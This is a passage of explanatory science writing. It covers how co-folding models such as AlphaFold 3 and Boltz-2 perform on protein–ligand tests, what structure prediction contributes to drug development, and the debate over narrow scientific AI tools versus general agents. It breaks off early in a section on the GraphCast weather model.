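DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off Isomorphic Labs published the best-known co-folding model, AlphaFold 3, in May 2024. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes a network that keeps AlphaFold 2's table of residue pairs, extends it to the ligand's atoms, and relies much less on the alignment. A diffusion model then produces the coordinates. To train it, the developers shift the atoms of a solved structure by random amounts and have it predict their original positions. It learns local chemistry, such as bond lengths, from small shifts and the overall arrangement from large ones.

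To predict a new structure, the program starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step. In its simplest form, one step is

x′ = x + [(σ − σ′)/σ] (D − x),

where x is an atom's current position, D is the network's estimate of its final position, σ is the current noise level and σ′ is the next, lower one. If the noise level falls from 10 Å to 8 Å, each atom moves a fifth of the way toward its estimated position. Then the network makes a new estimate. The early estimates resemble an average of many possible structures, and the later ones settle on a single structure. Different random starts can lead to different results, so users typically generate 25 structures and keep the one with the highest confidence.

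Because the diffusion model moves individual atoms instead of amino-acid pieces, it can handle almost any molecule. But it produces sharp local detail even where the overall arrangement is uncertain, and may predict a neat fold for a stretch of protein that is floppy. The designers reduced this problem by adding predictions from an older version of AlphaFold, which shows such stretches as loose loops, to the training data.

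The main alternatives were docking programs, which take a protein structure, try many poses for the ligand and score each with approximate physics. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly on the PoseBusters test set without being given the pocket's location, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. With the pocket given, AlphaFold 3 reached 93% and the docking program AutoDock Vina about 60%.

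Beating earlier software does not make AlphaFold 3 superhuman. On ten RNA molecules from the 2022 CASP round, it did worse than the best entry, which human experts helped produce. Many of the same tests include two other co-folding models, Chai-1 from Chai Discovery and Boltz-2, an open-source model from MIT that also predicts how strongly a ligand binds.

### Destroying the pocket

Masters and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned physics would move a ligand once nothing held it in place. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, with its natural ligand ATP. Positively charged residues in the binding pocket anchor ATP, which is negatively charged. They tested three versions of the enzyme, each replacing all eleven residues whose side chains touch ATP. The first used glycine, which has almost no side chain, leaving the pocket bare. The second used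 phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily rings should fill the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

They gave these sequences to AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 (the predecessor of Boltz-2) and RoseTTAFold All-Atom. With glycine, all four left ATP where it was. With phenylalanine, some moved it partway out of the pocket, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom kept it entirely inside. The dissimilar residues did not move it out of the pocket either, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the researchers repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex outside the training data. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 again predicted nearly the same pose every time, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed even on the unmutated protein.

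AlphaFold 3 then predicted poses for 285 other complexes with the same three changes. More than half of the poses it had predicted correctly before the changes stayed in the same place. Among its high-confidence predictions, 42% to 52% still matched the original pose after the changes, compared with 78% for intact proteins.

Physical simulations confirmed that most of these poses were wrong. The exception was the version with the glycine change, where ATP could still bind to the protein's backbone. It spent 42% of the time bound, compared with 61% for the intact CDK2, so leaving it in the pocket was a reasonable prediction. In the other two versions, ATP never stayed bound.

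The test is also somewhat unfair to the models. Much of the input probably still describes the intact protein, as in the mutation experiments on single proteins, and a co-folding model has to place the ligand somewhere. Lu and Huang (2026) note in *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* that such models often train only on molecules that bind, so their confidence scores presuppose binding. This may explain why the ligand stays near its old pocket, but overlapping atoms are still errors.

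Changes to the ligand produced more varied results. The researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which blocks the hydrogen bonds that hold it in its enzyme. Chai-1 moved the sugar away after the first methyl group, AlphaFold 3 moved it gradually, and Boltz-1 was slowest to respond. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket, but Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly changed their predictions. The models evidently learned something about physical forces, though which forces varies by model.

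### Distance from the training data

If co-folding models mainly reproduce poses from their training data, their accuracy should fall as complexes become less similar to that data. Škrinjar and colleagues tested this with Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they compared. They scored each complex from 0 to 100 for similarity to its closest training example, based on how much of the pocket the two shared and how well their ligands' poses overlapped.

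All four models (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 3) were less accurate on complexes less similar to their training data. *Co-Folding Models*, in the trade magazine IPT, puts the success rate at about 20% for the most novel poses. The usual tests consist mostly of familiar cases. In PoseBusters, 87% of the complexes score above 50 for similarity, which helps explain AlphaFold 3's high accuracy on that test. For unfamiliar complexes, the models usually still got the shape of the pocket roughly right but placed the ligand incorrectly inside it.

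Škrinjar and colleagues also tried copying the pose of the most similar ligand in the training data. On familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3, at least by the 2 Å measure. The copying method had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the true answer to choose which ligand to copy. Still, its success shows that a familiar complex may require little new reasoning.

The researchers also gave a conventional docking program the protein in the exact shape it takes with the ligand bound, and the program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. It used only the geometry of the binding pocket and approximate forces between atoms. So the unfamiliar complexes are not inherently harder, and nothing about them requires knowledge from outside chemistry. In practice, nobody has the exact shape in advance, and when the program had to use shapes predicted by AlphaFold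 3, its accuracy also fell as the complexes became less familiar.

Physics-based methods can even outperform co-folding. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* compares methods for placing peptides (short chains of amino acids). On complexes unlike the training data, the physics-based program HADDOCK clearly beat the co-folding models, and its top-ranked pose was high quality 73.7% of the time. HADDOCK also had an easier task, because the protein did not need to change shape.

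### New ligands for a viral protein

Drug developers often work on one protein for years and make hundreds of related molecules. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested co-folding in this setting on Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. They had unpublished crystal structures of Mac1 with 551 ligands, 489 of which were clear enough to judge a prediction against.

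AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed roughly 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and the docking program DOCK3.7 placed 40%. Accuracy hardly depended on how closely a ligand resembled molecules in the training data. This seems to contradict Runs N' Poses, but the two studies measure familiarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical formulas, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared pockets and poses, and a chemically new ligand can still sit in a known pocket in a known way. Mac1's pocket was very familiar, since up to 326 earlier molecules from Kim's team were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs.

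The protein's own movements were much harder to predict. In 20 of the structures, a loop of Mac1 had swung open by about 8 Å, and AlphaFold 3 missed all 20. It correctly predicted 4 of 19 backbone flips, and predicted eight that had not occurred. Even so, it often put the ligand in the right place. *Assessing State-Specific Accuracy of Cofolding Models for Kinases and GPCRs* reports the same mismatch in two large families of drug targets. A model that calculated the forces between ligand and protein would be unlikely to place the ligand correctly so often while getting the protein's shape wrong.

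The researchers had also measured potency for 202 of the ligands. Boltz-2's predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the measurements, clearly better than docking. But its average error was about 1.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), a unit of binding energy, which is worse than the 0.93 from guessing the average for every ligand. Adjusting the predictions with a straight line fitted to the measured values reduced the error to 0.7.

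Every molecule in the Mac1 set binds, but early in a drug project, researchers need to find the few binders among millions of other molecules. Kim and colleagues therefore used three earlier screens, in which researchers had docked between 138 million and 1.7 billion molecules and tested hundreds in the laboratory. The table shows how well each method separated binders from non-binders. The score is the percent chance that a randomly chosen binder ranks above a randomly chosen non-binder, so random guessing would score 50.

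| Target | Molecules tested | Binders | DOCK3.7 | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 56.1 |
| AmpC, a bacterial enzyme | 1,293 | 247 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 60.5 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | about 71 | about 71 | 46.4 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was nearly useless for this purpose, and Boltz-2 performed similarly to a docking program that runs about 10,000 times faster. The original teams had used docking to choose the molecules, which favors docking in this comparison, although they deliberately included some molecules with poor docking scores. The molecules were also far more varied than the Mac1 ligands and less similar to the training data. Kim and colleagues suggest using docking to find new ligands and co-folding to improve them.

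### Right shapes, wrong odds

Users normally see only a handful of a co-folding model's possible outputs. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) introduces a way to map the rest for Boltz-2, including structures that would appear less than once in a million ordinary runs. The method changes some of the random numbers behind one prediction, reruns the later steps, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favors rarely visited structures. Correcting for this preference then recovers the probability that Boltz-2 itself gives each structure.

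A real protein also moves among shapes, and the probability of each depends on its energy. For two states with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the difference in free energy is kT ln(p₁/p₂), where kT is about 0.59 kcal/mol at room temperature. In experiments, the tiny designed protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, so folding lowers its free energy by only 0.59 × ln(55/45), or 0.12 kcal/mol. Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving the folded state. If that were the physical probability of being unfolded, folding would lower the free energy by 6.3 kcal/mol.

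The same overconfidence appeared with larger proteins, where predictions usually favored a shape that crystallographers had already recorded. For the enzyme Src kinase, Boltz-2 produced only the inactive form, though the parts that fluctuated most in its predictions were the ones that move when the enzyme becomes active.

The best evidence that these models have learned physics comes from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that opens and closes as it delivers amino acids to the ribosome. Boltz-2 generated a half-open shape, between the two crystal forms, that doesn't appear in its training data. One standard model of atomic forces has an energy minimum at exactly that point, while another has only a change in the energy's slope there. But Boltz-2 gave the half-open shape a probability of just 0.018%. When Hasyim added GDP, Boltz-2 kept the protein almost entirely closed, even though GDP accompanies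 the open form in experiments.

Hasyim also measured memorization directly in three complexes from Runs N' Poses. In one, the correct pose closely resembled a training example, so recall and physics would have given the same answer. In another, Boltz-2 found the correct pose 74% of the time, even though that pose resembled nothing in the training data. In the third, it never found the correct pose. Every pose it predicted instead was more than 20 Å away and looked more like training ligands than the true pose did. Boltz-2 also made basic chemical errors. The antibiotic aurodox has eleven carbon atoms with a fixed handedness, and Boltz-2 typically gave five of them the wrong one. Hasyim left off the model's optional corrections for such errors to see what the network itself had learned.

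### More data or more physics

Like AlphaFold 2, co-folding models beat earlier software without fully learning the physics, at least on familiar kinds of complexes. But a lead that depends on known examples may disappear on new chemistry, where drug developers most need help. A defender of the whole-world claim could argue that narrow systems stall in this way, and that further progress will require broader knowledge.

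Specialists do propose giving these models broader knowledge, but that knowledge is about chemistry. Masters and colleagues want models to be consistent with known physical forces, and Škrinjar and colleagues want both physics and more varied data. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, sees the field moving toward synthetic data from physics-based methods and toward the thousands of crystal structures that drug companies keep private. These proposals are expert opinion about what is missing, which is weaker evidence than a trial. Several trials have now produced mixed results.

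Adding more of the same kind of data did little to help the models generalize. Boltz-2 trained on nearly two more years of public structures than Boltz-1, over 25,000 additional entries. Yet Škrinjar and colleagues found it no more accurate than Boltz-1 on complexes equally dissimilar to each model's training data. The extra structures only meant that more of the test complexes resembled the training data.

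OpenDDE, which its developers describe in *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026), is an open model much larger than AlphaFold 3. It predicted 66.4% of new antibody complexes acceptably, compared with 51.0% for the best rival. The gain did not extend to unfamiliar small molecules. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that OpenDDE succeeded on 16% of 90 of the least familiar ligands in Runs N' Poses, while AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 29%.

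Physics helped with some tasks. A version of Boltz-1 that pushes atoms apart while it builds the structure removed most of the impossible geometry, but its accuracy still fell as the test cases became more novel. *Pyrite* (2026) used a standard physical estimate of binding energy to rank the poses from three public models, and the ranking barely beat chance. Physical scores were more useful for proteins that researchers had designed to bind a target. Lu and Huang cite an analysis of 3,766 lab-tested designs, in which adding physical measures to the prediction models' own scores helped to separate binders from non-binders. Many designs that AlphaFold 3 scored highly did not bind.

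The clearest improvement came from Isomorphic Labs (2026), whose proprietary system IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar group in Runs N' Poses, from about 23% to 50% according to the blogger Dubach. The decline on new chemistry is therefore not a fixed limit of specialized systems. Isomorphic Labs keeps the source of the gain secret, but in Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, it mentions public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is making progress with public data.

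As far as their developers have disclosed, none of these attempts added knowledge of people or of the system's own situation. No one has directly tested whether giving a co-folding model such knowledge would improve its poses. The docking results on unfamiliar complexes suggest that the model would gain very little.

People's priorities do shape the training data, as they did for AlphaFold 2. The largest group of similar complexes in Runs N' Poses consists of 171 structures of one coronavirus enzyme, many of them from the search for COVID-19 drugs. OpenBind, a British program with £8 million in government funding, now produces protein–ligand data specifically for training AI (University of Oxford, *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery*, 2026). Its first target was an enzyme from enterovirus A71, which Rosetta Commons calls a key target for pandemic preparedness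 (*OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning*, 2026).

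## Drug discovery: what remains after the structure is predicted

A structure prediction can show a chemist how a molecule might attach to a protein. To become a medicine, the molecule also has to reach that protein in a patient, do more good than harm, and win regulatory approval. The whole process can cost as much as $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

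In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2026) illustrate the stages with saquinavir, the first approved drug to block HIV's protease, an enzyme the virus needs to replicate.

### One medicine from target to approval

Drug development starts with choosing a target. Early in the AIDS epidemic, researchers disabled HIV's protease with mutations and found that the new virus particles could not infect cells. Experiments like this show what a protein does in a disease and what happens when it stops working. A structure can't establish either, though it can suggest what to test. Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, helped the team propose that three sperm proteins join to recognize the egg. The team then had to confirm the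 idea with experiments.

The next step is to find a molecule that binds the target. Structural biologists solved the shape of HIV's protease in 1989, and chemists designed molecules to fit its well-defined pocket. A structure helps most at this stage, because chemists can test molecules in the pocket by computer before making them. AlphaFold 2 can now predict the shape of many such proteins. DeepMind left viral proteins out of its public database for safety reasons, so chemists would have to run the program themselves for HIV's protease. They also need to know how strongly each molecule binds, which the protein's shape alone doesn't show and co-folding models predict with uneven accuracy.

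Chemists then adjust the molecule so that it binds its target more tightly and doesn't bind other proteins. For this they want a structure of the target with the molecule in its pocket, and often a new one after each important change. They also have to get the drug into the blood and keep it there. Only about 4% of a dose of the first version of saquinavir reached the bloodstream, partly because enzymes in the gut and liver broke it down. Nobody could have foreseen this problem from the shape of the drug's target, HIV's protease. Doctors later prescribed saquinavir with ritonavir, which blocks the enzymes that break it down.

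Toxicity tests follow, mostly in animals. Researchers measure how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and look for damage to organs and DNA at a range of doses. They may be able to use predicted structures of other human proteins to identify some unwanted binding, but not to determine the dose at which the drug causes liver failure.

If the results are good enough, regulators allow trials in people. The main question is then whether blocking the target helps patients. For HIV protease inhibitors, the trials showed a large fall in the amount of virus in the blood. Such results depend on the biology of the disease and on how people behave, neither of which follows from a protein's structure. Patients have to enroll, stay in the trial and take their pills on time, and with HIV, missed doses can let resistant viruses take over.

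The US Food and Drug Administration approved the HIV drug saquinavir in 1995. Development took six years instead of the usual 10 to 15 because regulators had created faster reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic. The faster reviews saved at least four years, probably more than having the protein's structure from the start would have.

The company also has to manufacture the drug. It needs a reliable way to make the pure compound in bulk, and it needs a pill that lasts on the shelf. Both depend on the drug's chemistry rather than the shape of its target.

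### If structures were free and perfect

Trials have three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% pass phase 3. A drug that enters phase 1 therefore has a chance of about

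0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 0.064

of passing all three, or roughly one in 16. The final FDA review removes a few more, which this estimate ignores.

To see where the money goes, suppose that half of all programs reach human trials and that each program costs $20 million before trials, $15 million in phase 1, $40 million in phase 2 and $150 million in phase 3. These costs are assumed round numbers. The table shows how many attempts a company would need at each stage for every drug that passes phase 3, with totals calculated before rounding.

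| Stage | Attempts per success | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | 31.5 | $20 million | $630 million |
| Phase 1 | 15.7 | $15 million | $236 million |
| Phase 2 | 11.0 | $40 million | $441 million |
| Phase 3 | 3.6 | $150 million | $545 million |

The sum is about $1.85 billion. Estimates as high as $2.6 billion usually also count what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

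Hill and Stein estimate that solving a protein structure by experiment costs around $100,000 or more. If structures were free and every program needed twenty of them, the company would save $2 million per program, or $63 million per successful drug, which is 3.4% of the total cost. If a 12-year project would otherwise have stood idle for a full year while somebody solved the structure, having it from the start would bring approval about 8% sooner. Most projects would gain less, because biologists can study a protein's function in the meantime and many popular targets already have structures.

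The effect on the chance of approval is harder to estimate because it depends on why drugs fail. If perfect structures helped chemists avoid side effects and so prevented a tenth of the failures in phase 1, 73% of drugs would pass that phase, and the overall chance of approval would rise from 6.4% to 6.6%. If they prevented a tenth of the failures in every phase, the overall chance would be 0.73 × 0.397 × 0.3475, or about 10%. The same number of candidates would then yield over 50% more approved drugs.

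The higher figure is too optimistic for structures alone. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because the target matters less to the disease than researchers had thought, and even a perfect structure doesn't correct that mistake. But 10% may be achievable for a set of tools that also predict binding strength, toxicity and the effect of blocking a target. Small improvements at several stages multiply, so the modest result for structures doesn't set a limit on narrow tools in general.

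### AI-designed drugs as of late 2026

Isomorphic Labs is trying to build tools for the drug discovery work that remains after structure prediction. When it presented its design system IsoDDE in February 2026, the company acknowledged that understanding structures had not been enough for real drug programs. IsoDDE also estimates binding strength, and the company says it does so more accurately than the best physics-based methods and at a fraction of their cost. It can identify new binding pockets from a protein's sequence alone, and in some cases it has correctly modeled pockets that open only when a ligand binds.

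None of Isomorphic Labs' own drugs had entered human trials by mid-November 2026. The company had been working with the drug makers Novartis and Eli Lilly since 2024 (Fortune, 2025), but Dina (2026) described its drugs as still preclinical. Two weeks later, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. It reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immunology and said it was moving its first programs towards clinical trials. Investors evidently expect a great deal from the system, but there is no evidence yet on whether its molecules help patients.

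Other companies are further along. The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial* (Chu) reports that it also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a direct comparison. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

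Zasocitinib may not count as an AI drug. Nimbus used physical simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. Its research president, Peter Tummino, declined to call it the "first AI-approved drug," since the company had identified the compound in 2020. The case is good evidence for computational chemistry but rather weak evidence for AlphaFold's descendants.

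Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, has a stronger claim to the label. Insilico reports that generative AI found both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK, which a lead investigator says nobody had linked to fibrosis before. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on placebo. The difference is promising, but the trial was small and short. Dosing began in September 2026 in a phase 3 trial with about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to its registry entry.

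Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimize an asthma antibody, GB-0895, which is now in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug did not get past an early trial. As of October 2026, AIAIAI.FYI lists no AI-discovered or AI-designed drug that has full FDA approval.

AI-discovered drugs seem to pass phase 1 trials more often than other drugs, though Bilodeau cautions that the advantage may not last in later trials. In early counts of a few drugs, 80% to 90% passed phase 1 but only about 40% passed phase 2, close to the usual rate. One would expect this if AI has so far produced better molecules without choosing much better targets.

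### How AlphaFold changed research

New drugs take too long to develop to show the effect of a tool from 2021, so the economists Hill and Stein looked for effects earlier in the process. In July 2021, DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once. About 8% of the 570,000 proteins in the database that Hill and Stein used already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little for them. Hill and Stein compared these proteins with the rest before and after the release.

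Basic research on the newly predicted proteins grew by 16% to 25% relative to the others, or by 35% to 40% counting only 2024. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, by Sun, Choi and Yin, also treats the release as a natural experiment and argues that AI can widen the range of research.

Hill and Stein found no detectable increase in early drug research on the same proteins, which they measured by counting published tests of small molecules against each one. The result is uncertain because the margin of error is wide and drug companies keep many tests secret. Hill and Stein doubt the reason is that structural biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter for drugs. They cite an estimate that as many as 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets and that approved drugs act on only about 15% of these. More likely, companies will not search for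 a molecule until somebody has shown what the protein does in a disease.

A comparison with genetics supports this explanation. After researchers link a gene to a disease, related patent applications more than double within four to five years. *What Was AlphaFold?*, a critical essay from a North Carolina professors' association (AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project), takes this figure from work by Hill and Stein. Knowing that a protein matters in a disease seems to attract far more drug development than knowing its shape.

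Scientists in many fields report a similar shift in what slows their work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and over 2,600 specialized AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). The scientists also spent substantial time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.

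Google employs many of the study's researchers, and the scientists estimated the time savings themselves. But a company that sells AI has little reason to exaggerate the backlog. In an interview with Gamble, Codreanu said that AI may not yet be very good at the tasks that still constrain discovery.

### Medicine or structural biology as the domain

If the domain is medicine, AlphaFold covers only a small part of it. It helps researchers find and adjust molecules, occasionally helps them identify a target, and contributes little to the later stages of drug development, where most drugs fail. A defender of the whole-world claim can fairly say that AlphaFold has not mastered medicine and so does not show that a system can master medicine without a model of the world.

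The other reading treats structural biology as a real domain, since it was a profession with its own laboratories, journals and Nobel Prizes long before AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 largely answered the field's central question, how to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. It seems arbitrary to deny that the field was a domain only because a machine turned out to be good at it. By the same standard, a crystallographer who spent a career on protein shapes and never treated a patient would not have mastered a domain either.

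AlphaFold has not replaced experimental structural biologists. Hill and Stein found that experimenters deposited structures at the same rate as before, and that leading journals still published them. In their survey of structural biologists, quoted by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, only 6% trust predictions enough to skip experimental validation always or most of the time, while 42% usually don't and 29% never do. Part of this may be habit, since people with rare skills like to keep using them, but there are also good reasons for doing experiments. In a comparison of around 100 proteins, Terwilliger and colleagues found that AlphaFold had clearly misplaced about 10% of the residues it predicted with very high confidence. Experimenters can also choose the conditions, such as solving a protein with a drug attached or at a particular acidity, while AlphaFold usually predicts a default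 shape.

To work out a structure from X-ray data, crystallographers usually start from a similar solved structure. By early 2024, when no closely similar structure had been solved, over half of those who used a starting model and identified it chose an AlphaFold prediction.

AlphaFold solved the central prediction problem of structural biology for most single proteins, but it doesn't do the whole job of a structural biologist. Its success is still serious evidence against the expert-level version of the whole-world claim, since the problem had occupied experts for decades. To do the rest of the job, AlphaFold would mostly need knowledge of chemistry and the ability to do experiments.

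Medicine requires much more than protein structures, but a large part of the rest is knowledge of cells, organs and diseases. Knowledge of minds and institutions is most clearly needed for running trials, dealing with regulators and getting patients to take their pills. A better medical predictor might need to model organs such as the liver rather than people's minds, so AlphaFold's small effect on medicine does not show that modeling minds is necessary.

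### Narrow tools or general agents

Some people who fear general AI cite AlphaFold when they argue that society should speed up narrow scientific tools and slow down large language models. They point out that the best-known scientific advances from AI came from systems like AlphaFold, while most of the dangers come from general models. MIRI explored a more ambitious version of this hope in a thought experiment about a purely medical AI.

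The opposing view is that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general digital agents that can take over many kinds of work. Medical progress depends on industries that develop, manufacture and deliver new treatments. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners also needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. On this view, general agents are both useful and dangerous because they can do almost anything, and nobody can remove the danger while keeping all of the benefit.

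Most of the work on saquinavir lay outside structure prediction, which supports the first half of this argument. An agent that could help with all of that work would be worth more than a tool for one step. It doesn't follow that a single general system has to do it. People already do, and a predictor of liver toxicity or a better way to choose targets could help them without modeling regulators.

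In practice, scientists combine the two kinds of AI. Codreanu and colleagues found that researchers use language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized models for predictions and data in their own field, with little overlap. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of AlphaFold, the leading narrow tool, now pairs its prediction models with agents that reason about biological systems. The distinction is even less clear when agents run prediction tools themselves.

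General agents also face the bottleneck in testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. Hall likewise reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Each patient in rentosertib's phase 3 trial takes the drug or a placebo for a year, and an agent cannot shorten that year by thinking faster. But it could help choose a better drug for the trial, recruit patients sooner or run several trials at once.

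If people remain willing and able to do the rest of the work, narrow tools can improve medicine one stage at a time, at the pace of human organizations. Handing the whole process to AI might be faster, but an AI that recruits patients and negotiates with regulators needs a good model of people.

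## GraphCast and its successors: global weather up to two weeks ahead

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, whereas it can take a decade to find out whether a predicted protein structure led to a useful medicine. Forecasters have therefore long kept detailed scores. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the traditional rate of progress at one extra day of forecast skill per decade. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind presented in December 2022, forecasts global weather up to ten days ahead without any equations of physics. It learned from 39 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere turns into the next.

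### From measurements to a forecast

Conventional forecasting begins with measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. These leave large gaps, especially over the oceans. Data assimilation turns the measurements into an analysis, a complete estimate of the current atmosphere. A supercomputer then uses the laws of physics to simulate how the atmosphere will develop.

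Data assimilation starts from a forecast issued a few hours earlier and corrects it with the new measurements. For a single temperature, the rule is

analysis = forecast + [a² / (a² + b²)] × (measurement − forecast),

where a is the forecast's typical error and b the measurement's. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 20°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 0.5°C. The factor in brackets is 0.8, so the analysis is 21.6°C. Real systems correct millions of values together, and physical relationships let a measurement in one place improve the estimate in others. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organization with the most accurate physical models in the world, searches for the starting state from which its simulation best fits all the measurements over several hours.

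Small errors in the analysis grow as the simulation runs. Forecasters estimate the resulting uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. If a storm hits a town in 10 of 50 forecasts, the chance of the storm hitting is about 20%. ECMWF's main single forecast is called HRES, and its ensemble is called ENS.

GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reanalysis produced by ECMWF. A reanalysis applies data assimilation to past weather. ERA5 combines old measurements with a 2016 version of ECMWF's physical model to reconstruct decades of global weather hour by hour.

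### How GraphCast works

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the atmosphere on a grid of 1,038,240 points, about 28 kilometers apart at the equator. Each point has five surface variables (temperature, pressure, precipitation and two components of the wind) and six variables at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere, including temperature, humidity and wind. That makes 227 values per point and about 236 million in all. GraphCast takes in the current state and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours later. It also receives the amount of sunlight, the time of day and year, the position and elevation of each point, and whether the point is land or sea.

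The network first transfers the data from the grid to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spread evenly over the globe. To build the mesh, the designers began with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and split every triangle into four, six times over. They kept the links from every stage, so the links range from about 110 to about 7,000 kilometers long.

The main calculation on the mesh is message passing. For each link, a small neural network computes a message from the data at both ends. Each node then adds up the messages that reach it and uses the sum to update its own data. GraphCast does this 16 times, with different learned parameters each time. The long links let conditions over the Pacific affect the calculation for Europe within a few rounds. The network then transfers the result back to the grid as a predicted change, which the program adds to the current state.

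To forecast further ahead, GraphCast uses its own prediction as the new input. Repeating this 40 times produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialized chip. ECMWF's simulation takes about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores, though it produces a more detailed forecast.

In training, GraphCast adjusted its parameters to reduce a weighted squared error. For each grid point i, the loss is

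Σ s_j w_j a_i (predicted value − ERA5 value)²,

summed over the variables j and then averaged over all points and forecast steps. The factor a_i is the area that the point represents. The factor s_j puts variables with different units on a common scale, according to how much each normally changes in six hours. The designers chose w_j to reflect importance, so dense air near the ground counts for more than thin air high up. For the first 300,000 updates, GraphCast predicted only one step. In the last 11,000 it ran forecasts of up to 12 steps, so that training also penalized errors that build up over three days.

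### Tests against physical simulations

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on the weather of 2018, which was not in GraphCast's training data. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, where the weights in GraphCast's loss were smallest. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast's lead was statistically significant on 99.7% of the remaining combinations. The researchers left out rain and snow because ERA5 has known biases in precipitation.

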